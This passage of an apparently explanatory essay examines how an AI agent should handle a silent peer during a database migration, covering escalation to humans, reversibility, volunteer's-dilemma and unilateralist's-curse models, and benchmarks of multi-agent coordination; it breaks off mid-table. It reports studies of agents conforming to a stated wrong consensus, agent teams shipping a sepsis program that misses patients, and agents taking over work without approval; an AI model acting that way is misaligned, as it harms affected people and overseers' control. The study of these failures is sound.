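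A has reason to be cautious partly because it doesn't know why B is silent. OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's whole situation or what other safeguards exist. If the engineer paused B because records were going missing, deleting the old columns could destroy the data needed to recover them. A copy would leave that data in place and might help the investigation. A's ignorance is therefore a strong reason not to touch the live tables but only a weak reason not to copy them. Copying still carries some risk, because if B is slow due to an overloaded database, copying every table will slow it further.

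Another reason is that waiting usually keeps more options open. While A waits, the engineer can still let it take over, but nobody can restore a deleted column without a backup. This argument hardly applies to the copy, but it can apply to steps that look reversible at first. If A backed up the live tables before converting them, it could safely undo the conversion only until customers began placing orders in the new layout. After that, restoring the backup would erase their orders.

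Accountability matters too, because a company that loses customer records will want to know who decided to delete them. An engineer who approved the deletion can explain the decision. If A acted alone, the engineer may have to answer for a choice that no person made, and even a complete log of A's actions would not replace the missing approval. For the copy, it is probably enough for A to leave a short note saying where it put the copy and when it will delete it, which the engineer can check later.

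The engineer also needs to predict what agents will do. Someone who pauses B expects the migration to stop. If other agents might resume it whenever they thought it best, the engineer would have to find and pause every agent with access to the database. OpenAI similarly says that publishing default behaviour lets people anticipate what a model will do without writing instructions for every case. An unexpected copy disrupts fewer plans than an unexpectedly resumed migration, but it could still cause trouble if the company has promised to keep customer data in one place.

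### Arguments against caution

Delay can also do harm. If A refuses to test on a copy until the engineer returns, the company loses up to two hours of testing and gains almost nothing. Delay matters most for the live migration if the new release closes a security hole, because customers get the fix only when the migration is finished. But A still wouldn't know why B stopped, and a failed takeover could leave the company with both a broken database and an open security hole. Urgency is a better reason to find someone who can quickly approve the takeover than to act without approval. Adopting a rule without exceptions means accepting that in some emergencies nobody will answer, A's judgement will be correct and customers will suffer because it waited.

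OpenAI also warns that if an agent keeps asking about trivial actions, users may get into the habit of confirming everything. Suppose A asks for permission to copy the database, then to start the test, then to delete the copy, and the engineer approves all three without much thought. The fourth request, to delete columns from the live tables, looks much like the others, so the engineer approves it just as quickly. Asking about the reversible steps has weakened the check on the irreversible one. This is a good reason to let A make the copy without asking, but not to let it change the live tables without asking, since one important question per migration is unlikely to create that habit.

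A cautious agent can hold up others. For example, a third agent might be unable to update the company's mobile app until A deploys the release. A could reduce this delay by testing on the copy and sharing the results, so that work on the app can begin. Finishing the live migration would end the delay if it went well, but if it went badly, everyone who uses the database would have to stop. A's delays and mistakes both do more harm when more agents depend on it.

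These arguments support a default that depends on whether A can undo a step without help. A should be free to make the copy unless there is a specific reason not to, such as a privacy rule, but it should not change the live tables until the engineer approves. Treating both steps alike would either waste the engineer's attention on copies or leave the live data exposed to unapproved changes.

The engineer can also settle much of this before the work starts. OpenAI recommends that a scope resolve the most consequential uncertainties early, which prevents unnecessary questions later. Here a few sentences from the engineer would be enough. They could say that if B is silent for an hour, A may test on a copy and may restart B once, unless the task list shows that someone has put the migration on hold. They could add that only the engineer may approve changes to the live tables. If the engineer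 doesn't think of this, A can suggest it when it receives the job, as the agent in the London example suggested a budget.

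## Escalating, and what to do in the meantime

If A's scope doesn't cover the live migration, someone with authority has to decide what happens to it. If A tells the engineer only that B is silent, the engineer will have to investigate before deciding anything. A good escalation gives the right person enough information to decide quickly, and leaves the work in a state that can last until they do.

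### When to escalate, and to whom

*AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, separates two kinds of escalation. An agent that lacks a needed skill should pass the task to another agent that has it. An agent should turn to a person when its confidence is low, the stakes are high or it has used up its retries. A system that confuses the two will either flood people with routine tasks or let risky decisions through without review.

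A should ask a person, because it lacks permission rather than skill. That person needs authority over B's missing work, so here A should ask the engineer who assigned both jobs. If B worked for another team, A's engineer couldn't approve a takeover but could contact that team.

AWS recommends that software trigger the escalation, because agents in a circular wait can all look healthy. Once a wait passes a set limit, the software should reassign the task, notify a person or do both.

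A should escalate well before taking over would be worthwhile. A message only interrupts whoever receives it, and A can withdraw it if B reports.

### What the message should contain

Suppose it is 14:00. B last reported progress at 13:00, the engineer is due to check in at 15:00, and the release should go out by 18:00. The database shows that 14 of 20 tables are in the new layout. A converted a copy of one of the other six in 15 minutes, so it expects all six to take about 90. Testing and deploying the release will take another 30 minutes, so someone has to decide by 16:00.

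| Part of the message | What A writes |
|---|---|
| What is missing | Six of 20 tables are still in the old layout, and the release needs all of them |
| Who owes it | B, under the migration task you assigned |
| Length of the silence | One hour. B last reported progress at 13:00 |
| What I have tried | I queried B at 13:15 and 13:45 and got no reply. The task list shows no hold, but I don't know whether someone paused B |
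| What happens by when | If you decide by 16:00, the release can go out by 18:00. If I hear nothing, I will leave the live tables alone and the release will be late |
| Proposed action | Restart B, unless someone paused it. You could also tell me to convert the six tables, or postpone the release |
| State of the work | I have changed nothing in the live database. I am testing the release on a copy |

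A should report what it observed and mark its guesses as guesses. If A wrote that B had crashed, the engineer might approve a restart without checking whether a colleague had paused B.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, adds the predicted side effects, the risk and the agent's confidence to requests for human approval in general. It also gives each request a deadline, after which the software follows a safe default from the organisation's policy. A's default is to leave the live tables alone. A can't override that default by writing that it will finish the migration at 16:00 unless the engineer objects, because that would treat silence as approval.

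Silence also differs from a refusal to decide. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, requires software to record the two differently. If the engineer replies that someone else should decide, A can go straight to that person, but without a reply, A doesn't know whether the engineer has seen the message.

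While it waits, A must leave the affected work in a state that can last for hours. If A has put the website into maintenance mode to prepare for the release, it should bring the site back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sorts actions by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all. Nobody can unsend an email, so A should not email customers about the release yet. In Tallam's design, an agent that escalates stays suspended until someone answers. Two other kinds of interruption have time limits, but escalation has none, so the agent could stay suspended indefinitely.

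### How AutoSwarm handles an overdue reply

*AutoSwarm* automates much of this for teams in which each agent has a supervisor. When an agent can't continue without an answer, the software works as follows:

1. It stores the question, the recipient, how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes.
2. It checks that the wait won't be circular.
3. It suspends only the step that needs the answer.
4. It matches replies to the stored question. A message that only confirms receipt doesn't end the wait.
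5. If the time runs out, it keeps the question open. Depending on the settings, the agent continues with the gap on record, or the question goes to the supervisor.
6. The supervisor seeks clarification, assigns a replacement or drops a dependency that the work no longer needs.

The software never treats an expired wait as an answer. A task can start only after every result it requires has met its acceptance conditions, which normally include a supervisor's review. A failed or cancelled task supplies no such result, so if B's migration failed, the software wouldn't start the release just because the migration task had ended.

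In the migration example, the engineer acts as the supervisor. The engineer could clarify by answering a question that B is stuck on, replace B by telling A to convert the last six tables, or drop the dependency, perhaps by releasing a version that works with the old layout.

In a test on 117 crafting problems from the game Minecraft, *AutoSwarm* handled 74.4% correctly, compared with 60.7% for a single agent using the same model. Without supervisors' reviews, the figure fell to 61.5%. No test removed only the handling of overdue replies, so these results don't show how much that handling helps.

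### More time, or a different agent

A supervisor who must choose between waiting for an agent and replacing it needs evidence about the work itself. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions of security protocols into formal models, which the program Tamarin then checks. An agent called the Architect writes the protocol's rules, another called the Auditor writes the security properties to test, and an Arbiter decides who works next. The Arbiter faced a choice similar to the supervisor's, although the timeouts in this system came from Tamarin, which had 300 seconds for each check, and not from silent agents.

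In one run, two of the Architect's checks timed out in a row. The Arbiter gave the Architect more turns and let it keep its history. The Architect rewrote the model three times, and both checks then passed, in 254 and 129 seconds.

In another run, the Arbiter cancelled the Auditor's turn after one failed check that had lasted less than half a second. While adding security properties, the Auditor had overwritten part of the Architect's rules. It had no authority to edit those rules, so it could not have fixed the fault by trying again. The Arbiter sent the Architect a description of the problem. The Architect repaired the rules, and the Auditor then finished its job.

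Although the Architect had ten minutes of timeouts and the Auditor had a nearly instant result, only the Architect kept its work. The main difference was that the Architect was working on its own rules and could repair them, while the Auditor had damaged something that only the Architect could edit. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the Architect was making progress, citing the shorter checking times. But those times came after the Arbiter's decision, so they show that the decision turned out well, not that the Arbiter had good evidence for it at the time.

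The two runs are examples, and persistent timeouts were rare. Across 149 tasks, 29 of 1,567 checks timed out, and the agent responsible resolved 93% of those timeouts within its own turn.

A can collect similar evidence for the engineer. If the number of converted rows is still rising, B probably just needs more time. If B stopped at a table for which another agent supplied a faulty list of fields, a replacement for B would get stuck there too, so the engineer should have the other agent correct its list.

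### Useful work while waiting

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built a system in which coding agents share a task list and a log of findings, with no orchestrator. Their instructions include detailed rules for waiting:

- Do useful independent work first. Wait only for a specific, required input from a peer that is starting or running.
- Name the missing input on the shared board, then read the board's response before deciding to wait.
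- Wait for at most 25 seconds at a time. The wait ends early if a peer publishes something or its session ends. Reconsider before waiting again.
- Don't fill the time with repeated polling, duplicate tests or paperwork.
- Never wait for a peer whose session has ended.

The software tracks each session, so agents don't have to guess whether a peer is still running. If a peer's session ends before its work is finished, an agent that needs the result builds the missing part itself, using whatever the peer has shared. This is safe because each agent works in a separate container and submits its own complete solution. A could follow the same rule on a copy of the database, but not on B's live tables, which belong to the whole company.

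When four of these agents built a retro games console, they spent 2% of their time waiting. Agents in a Claude Code team spent 44% of their time waiting on the same task and took 5.5 times as long. Across ten long tasks, two agents worked 1.5 to 2 times as fast as one. When Mao and colleagues hid what each peer was doing and whether it was running, two agents were slower than one, largely because they duplicated work.

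The agents also share partial results as soon as others can use them. A may not need the finished migration to make progress, since a list of the new columns would be enough to write most of its tests.

An agent should save a usable version of its own work before it waits. Claude Code's success rate on another set of ten programming tasks fell from 72% to 50% when Mao and colleagues told it to use helper agents. Most failed runs submitted no changes or ran out of time. Often the main agent had held back its final changes while waiting for helpers, and the harness shut down some of those helpers after ten minutes of continuous waiting.

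While the engineer is away, A can keep testing on the copy and do work that doesn't depend on the database. It can draft the deployment plan and the customer announcement, without sending the announcement. It can also do a dry run, in which the deployment tool lists the changes it would make without making them.

The copy can also help A interpret B's silence. If a similar table took 15 minutes on the copy, an hour without progress on the live table is suspicious, although the live database may be busier. A's report should make clear that successful tests on the copy don't complete the migration.

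### When many agents need the same person

The engineer may be supervising other agents that also have questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one fact it needs to finish its task. In each period it can search existing records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds. A central program coordinates all the agents.

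The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. Answers and successful searches are always correct. The costs are *w* for each period that a task remains unfinished, *c* for each search, *κ* for sending a question and *η* for the person's time answering it.

The records contain the fact with probability *p*. If they do, each search finds it with probability *α*. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

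*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

This chance falls with each failure, because repeated failures suggest that the records don't contain the fact. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, it is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds. The agent searches until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then asks. If the person isn't available, it keeps searching while

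*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected saving from another search, since a success avoids both the cost of an answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* = *η* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, an agent whose question is already pending stops searching after five failures. When it should first ask depends on the cost of sending the question.

| Cost of sending a question | Failed searches before asking |
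|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

Unlike most missing facts, permission may not exist yet. If nobody has given A permission to convert the live tables, no record will contain it, so *p* = 0 and A should ask without searching first.

Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching would take time away from that work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, when the agent has one unit of independent work, its best first move changes from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. So an agent that asks more often may be using the person's time well.

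The best choice also depends on what other agents need. Suppose three agents share an engineer who can answer one question per period. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 on the urgent task, 1 on the routine task and 0.5 on the minor task. The chance of finding the answer in the records is 75% for the urgent task, 10% for the routine one and zero for the minor one. The table shows the expected total loss.

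| Question the engineer answers first | Urgent and routine tasks only | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| Routine | 6.14 | 7.36 |
| Minor | – | 7.86 |

With two tasks, the engineer should answer the urgent question first. Once the minor task is added, the engineer should start with the routine question, because answering the urgent one would probably leave both other agents waiting for the engineer. While the engineer answers the routine question, the agent with the urgent question can search and will probably find its own answer, which frees the engineer for the minor question.

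Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on one task alone always puts the right question first. Their policy estimates how much each two tasks delay each other by sharing the same person. In 864 small simulated cases, it cost on average 0.07% more than the optimum and 18–31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking. They then tested it on language-model agents making purchasing decisions, with a scripted person. When searching was expensive, it saved 11% compared with a policy that ignored the sharing if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available.

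A usually can't see the other agents' questions, so it can't rank its own against them. But it can state its deadline and the consequences of a delay, which lets the engineer or a shared queue compare its question with the others.

An important limit of the model is that it treats the person's availability in each period as independent of earlier periods, so the expected wait stays the same however long the silence has lasted. In reality, an engineer who has missed two check-ins may be ill or may never have received the message.

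### When the person is silent too

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) studies agents whose users might not answer. Each member of a research group had an agent that could, for example, reschedule a meeting if its user was running late. An agent that waited for its user could hold up everyone else, but if it decided alone, it could make the wrong choice.

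Their agents planned a sequence of steps instead. An agent might ask its user, tell the other attendees that the meeting would start late, and then, if the user still hadn't answered, make the decision itself. The delay inconvenienced the attendees but gave the user more time to answer. The agents chose the sequence with the best expected result, taking into account the harm from interruptions, delays and wrong decisions. Users could also forbid particular actions or insist that the agent ask them. The group used the system for more than six months.

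A can plan several steps ahead as those agents did, but unlike them, it isn't entitled to decide when its user doesn't. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that modern versions must account for permissions and whether an action can be undone, and that more autonomy must not replace respect for the user's limits.

Suppose the engineer misses the 15:00 check-in. A has three main options.

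| Response | What A needs | Main cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act under authority given in advance | Written conditions that A can check | The risks of the approved action | The conditions don't fit what has happened |
| Try a second contact | Someone with authority over the migration | Another interruption | The contact doesn't know why B is silent |
| Stop safely | A state in which the work can stay | A late release | Stopping leaves something broken |

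If the engineer gave A suitable authority in advance, A should use it first. For example, if A was allowed to restart B once after an hour of silence, it could have done so at 14:00 without asking anyone. If the restart failed, that permission wouldn't extend to finishing the migration.

Without such authority, A could try a second contact at 15:15, which would leave 45 minutes for a decision. This might be an on-call database administrator who can approve changes to the live tables. A should tell this person that the engineer hasn't answered, and let the engineer know who else it has asked. Once one of them decides, A should tell the other that it no longer needs an answer. If they give conflicting instructions, A should leave the live tables alone until they agree.

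A colleague without authority can still help, for example by phoning the engineer or finding out whether anyone paused B. A can also ask the administrator for a smaller decision. An administrator who doesn't know the migration well may not let A finish it but may approve a restart. If the release closes a security hole, the administrator might switch off the vulnerable feature until the release is ready.

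If nobody has decided by 16:00, the release will miss its deadline. A should tell the people who depend on the release and correct its message to the engineer, who might otherwise rush a decision to meet a deadline that has already passed. It can continue testing on the copy until its shutdown timer runs out at 18:00. Before then, it should save its work and record where the copy is, which tables are still in the old layout and what it has asked each person. Then whoever returns first can decide without repeating A's investigation.

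## Why groups of agents may all wait or all act

So far, A has been the only agent waiting for B. In a larger company, separate agents for the mobile app, the sales reports and the billing system might all need the new database layout. If 20 agents are waiting when B goes silent, a rule that would be sensible for any one of them can fail. Each may assume that another has alerted the engineer, so none does, or several may start work on the same tables.

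### When everyone leaves the alert to someone else

An agent that alerts the engineer loses a little of its own working time, but every waiting agent benefits. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. Each of *n* players decides whether to volunteer without seeing the others' choices. A volunteer loses *c*, but if at least one player volunteers, every player gains *b*, which is more than *c*. If nobody volunteers, nobody gains anything. A player should therefore volunteer only if nobody else does.

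Ideally exactly one agent volunteers, but identical agents that can't communicate have no way to decide which one. They can only follow the same rule, under which each volunteers with some probability. Such a rule is a symmetric equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose sending an alert takes the sender *c* = 2 minutes and saves each of *n* agents *b* = 10 minutes. An agent that sends it is certain to gain 8 minutes, while one that stays silent gains 10 if another agent sends it and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others stay silent is *c*/*b*, or 2/10. Each agent therefore stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that all of them do is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

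| Waiting agents | Chance that a given agent sends the alert | Chance that nobody does | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% | 49% |

Adding agents makes each one so much less likely to act that the whole group becomes less reliable. Each agent saves an average of 8 minutes by leaving the decision to chance, the same as it would save by always sending the alert itself. In experiments, people volunteer more often than the formula predicts.

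The problem remains even if the agents aren't selfish. If ten agents care about the company's time as a whole, each counts an alert as saving 100 minutes instead of 10, and the same formula gives the best rule they can follow without coordinating. Under that rule, the chance that nobody acts falls to 1.3%, but the engineer gets 3.5 alerts on average.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer even when only one of those who offer has to do the job. So a lock service that picks one agent from those that offer can stop two from taking over together, but it can't ensure that any agent offers.

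### When the most confident agent decides

Now suppose the engineer has told all 20 agents that any of them may take over if B has clearly failed. B is still working, and each agent has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to take over. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An instruction that would be fairly safe for one agent will probably cause a premature takeover when 20 agents follow it.

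Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, the agents are unbiased and all want what is best for the group. Each estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic agent. If the action's harm equals the typical error, a single agent takes it about 16% of the time, but at least one of four agents does so about half the time.

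A group can also act too little for the same reason. If any of the 20 agents could pause the migration, and each had a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, they would stop a healthy migration 64% of the time. Being able to undo an action makes the curse milder, but agents that disagree may waste effort reversing each other's changes.

The remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is a principle of conformity. An agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this:

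- The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides, though they may still disagree afterwards.
- Each agent can assume that it is the most optimistic of the group, and ask whether the action would still be worthwhile in that case. In one version of the model, where the typical error is 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four.
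- Each agent can keep its own opinion but let the group, or one member of it, decide. Even an arbitrary rule such as "the tallest decides" works, because only one agent's error then matters. In the example, it would cut the chance of a wrong takeover from 64% to 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record is awkward for the principle. Much progress came from people who defied their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been a useful counterweight in periods when people deferred too much to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a much more serious problem for the principle.

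Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher can move a promising drug forward despite signs of side effects, because later trials will look for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. By this reasoning, the 20 agents can be less cautious if the database rejects every change that the engineer hasn't approved.

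Another objection, made in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, is that rational agents wouldn't simply act on their own impressions. An agent's decision matters only if all the others decline to act, and if they do, that is evidence that it should decline too. But according to the paper, even rational agents may still make the mistake in large groups, and they would do far better with a majority vote.

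When a peer goes silent, the principle makes sense for takeovers but not for alerts. An agent that is more cautious about taking over because 19 others could also do so is correcting a real bias. If it holds back an alert for the same reason, it makes the volunteer's dilemma worse. A redundant alert wastes a few minutes of the engineer's time, while a wrong takeover can corrupt the database.

### Copies of one model

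Both calculations assume that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for agents that run on the same model. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at the same moment to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all flooded it, and in one run only 117 of 2.4 million requests got through.

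When agents make identical choices, the risk is that all of them take over, rather than just one. The table again assumes 20 agents, each with a 5% chance of error. In the middle column, all the agents share a single judgement half the time and decide independently otherwise.

| What goes wrong | Independent | Identical half the time | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent wrongly takes over | 64% | 35% | 5% |
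| All 20 wrongly take over | Almost 0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| A majority vote wrongly approves a takeover | Almost 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

In every column, an average of one agent wrongly takes over. If the agents decide alike, mistakes are rarer, but all 20 agents make each one together, and a vote among them is no more reliable than one agent's opinion. The volunteer's dilemma also changes, because agents that reason alike may all send the alert or all leave it to someone else.

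Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But agents waiting for B all see that it hasn't responded and see the same entry on the task list, so they may still reach similar judgements.

### Agents that go along with a consensus

Agents can also lose their independence by hearing what others think. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested this in 22,500 trials with three models. Each model had to find an identifier by linking three facts in a long log. The researchers always gave it a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess and told it how many other AI models would check its answer, from none to five. When there were two or more checkers, the researchers also said that the checkers had all agreed on the wrong identifier.

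The researchers placed the task in text from three sources. The table shows the share of correct answers when the surrounding text came from software bug reports.

| Checkers | Stated consensus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Wrong answer | 23% | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | Wrong answer | 37% | 95% | 100% |

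These results are mostly about conformity, rather than the bystander effect in its usual sense, where people are less likely to help when others are present. Mentioning one checker with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with text from conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Accuracy also did not keep falling as the number of checkers rose from two to five.

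The checkers didn't exist, and no model had to decide whether to step in for another, but the results suggest how a mistake about B could spread. If two agents post that B has crashed, a third may accept this even though it has seen a message from the engineer pausing B. Using different models may help only a little. On the bug reports, GPT-5.4 did worse with five checkers from its own family than with five Claude checkers (29% against 47%), but on another set of texts it did better (62% against 43%).

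### When a problem falls outside everyone's job

People often feel less responsible for a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude agents. Each team had a manager that divided up the work and eight coders that couldn't message one another. The researchers compared these teams with a single agent doing the same job. They tested five models, with about 30 runs for each model in each arrangement.

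In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So neither a model's ability nor its result on one task predicts how safely a team of its copies will work on another.

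A separate model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix this. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them but didn't control them. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap.

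Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. In one arrangement, a coder served as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a list of safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
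|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Three measures each failed to reliably close the gap in the sepsis task: making every coder personally responsible for safety, telling coders to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review each other's work. This suggests that telling all 20 waiting agents to watch for trouble with B may work less well than assigning one of them to do it. However, no agent went silent in these experiments, and every team used Claude models.

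The coders may have been right to leave other modules alone. An agent that keeps to its assigned work is often following its instructions correctly, and under OpenAI's rules it may not have permission to do more. The safety lead could act because it had the duty and the authority. If the engineer makes A responsible for watching B without giving it permission to restart B or change the tables, A can only report what it finds.

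### When agents block each other

Two agents that both try to replace B can end up waiting for each other, which is called a deadlock, if each locks one of two databases that they both need. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the classic version of this problem, the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks are left on the table and nobody can eat.

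A separate copy of the model played each philosopher, and all five chose their actions at the same time without communicating. DPBench counts a deadlock as soon as every player holds exactly one fork, even though a player could still put theirs down. Each model played 20 or 30 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of games, Llama 4 Maverick in 77%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and GPT-5.2 in 25%. Players that chose at random deadlocked in only 13%, because they rarely all reached for the same side.

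The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that is far behind the best of late 2026.

| Change | Games with a deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two, at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Alternate players reach for opposite sides first | 0% | 0.73 |

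With one round of messages, each player could announce a plan but couldn't revise it after reading the others'. Three rounds gave the players time to settle on different moves, but required four to five times as many model calls. The rule about which fork to take first required no extra calls and produced the most meals. Asking players to think about what the others would do reduced deadlocks to 5%.

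Larger groups deadlocked less often in this game. With ten players, Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10%, probably because a deadlock required all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same time. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, each extra agent gives the others another reason to stay silent.

Making players act one at a time eliminated deadlocks for Gemini, Llama and GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games. It chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and games often ran out of time.

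### Choosing who acts

The 20 agents can avoid these problems if they know in advance which of them should act, or how to decide. The table compares four methods, assuming that each agent has a 5% chance of being unavailable and a 5% chance of wrongly judging a takeover worthwhile, and that these events are independent.

| Method | Chance that nobody alerts the engineer | Chance of a wrong takeover | Main weakness |
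|---|---|---|---|
| One named owner | 5% | 5% | The owner may be unavailable |
| A fixed order of three agents | 0.01% | 5% | Successors must know whether the owner has acted |
| Random delays | Almost 0% | 64% | Each agent still relies on its own judgement |
| Majority vote | Depends on whether someone calls a vote | Almost 0%, or 5% if the agents always agree | Slow, and agents may not share what they know |

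Naming an owner solves both the volunteer's dilemma and the unilateralist's curse, because no other agent has to decide whether to act. But if A is the owner and has crashed, the other 19 agents may keep waiting for an alert that A can't send.

A fixed order of succession covers this gap. If A hasn't acted after five minutes, the next agent on the list takes its place. That agent should step in only if A is unavailable, not if A has looked at the evidence and decided to leave B alone. If all three agents on the list could reconsider the decision in turn, the chance of a wrong takeover would rise from 5% to 14%. Succession is also less reliable if all three agents use the same model provider, because one outage could stop them all at once.

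With random delays, the agents need no list. Each agent picks a random moment to send the alert and stays silent if another has already sent one, much as followers in Raft wait a random time before starting an election. If 20 agents choose moments within a ten-minute window, the first acts after about half a minute on average. If an alert takes 10 seconds to appear on the task list, there is a 29% chance that a second agent sends one too. Spreading the delays over an hour cuts this to 5%, but the first alert then goes out after about three minutes on average.

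The harness should set these delays because copies of one model might choose similar numbers, which would defeat the purpose. Agents that can see one another also have a reason to keep waiting. Weesie (1994) explains in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that the decision then becomes how long to wait in the hope that someone else volunteers.

Voting is the best protection against independent errors, but it works badly if only one agent has the important evidence. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents had favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one agent out of 20 knows that the engineer paused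 B, the other 19 may outvote it.

For the migration, the engineer could tell A to send an alert after 30 minutes of silence, and name a second agent to send it at 35 minutes if no alert has appeared on the task list. The other 18 agents would report any evidence about B to whichever of the two was in charge. If the engineer also wanted to allow a takeover without further approval, only the agent in charge should have permission to start one.

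## How current agents behave when peers are silent or in the way

Instructions like these help only if agents follow them and can handle cases they don't cover. Researchers have tested agents whose peers miss a message, stop taking part or work against them. None of these experiments tests A's whole decision, in which a peer goes silent for an unknown reason and A can wait, escalate or take over. Some don't let the agent take over, and in others the peers are plainly active, but together they cover most parts of the decision.

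### When a colleague misses a request

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on UnCoBench, the benchmark closest to A's situation. A main agent has to answer a question using records that other agents hold. In one task, it must decide whether any of three candidates qualifies to run a mine, and work out that person's relocation package. One of the other agents knows about engineering qualifications, another about background checks, and so on. In each round, the main agent can question any number of them or wait.

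Each of the 1,000 tasks has four versions. In one, every colleague answers properly. In another, a colleague whose records the agent needs overlooks the first request, so the agent has to ask again. In the other two, a colleague's first answer is too vague to use or is about the wrong thing, such as April's background check instead of March's. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Correct, reliable colleagues | Correct, one missed request | Extra rounds after a missed request | Correct, one answer about the wrong thing |
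|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 1.06 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 1.00 | 74.1% |
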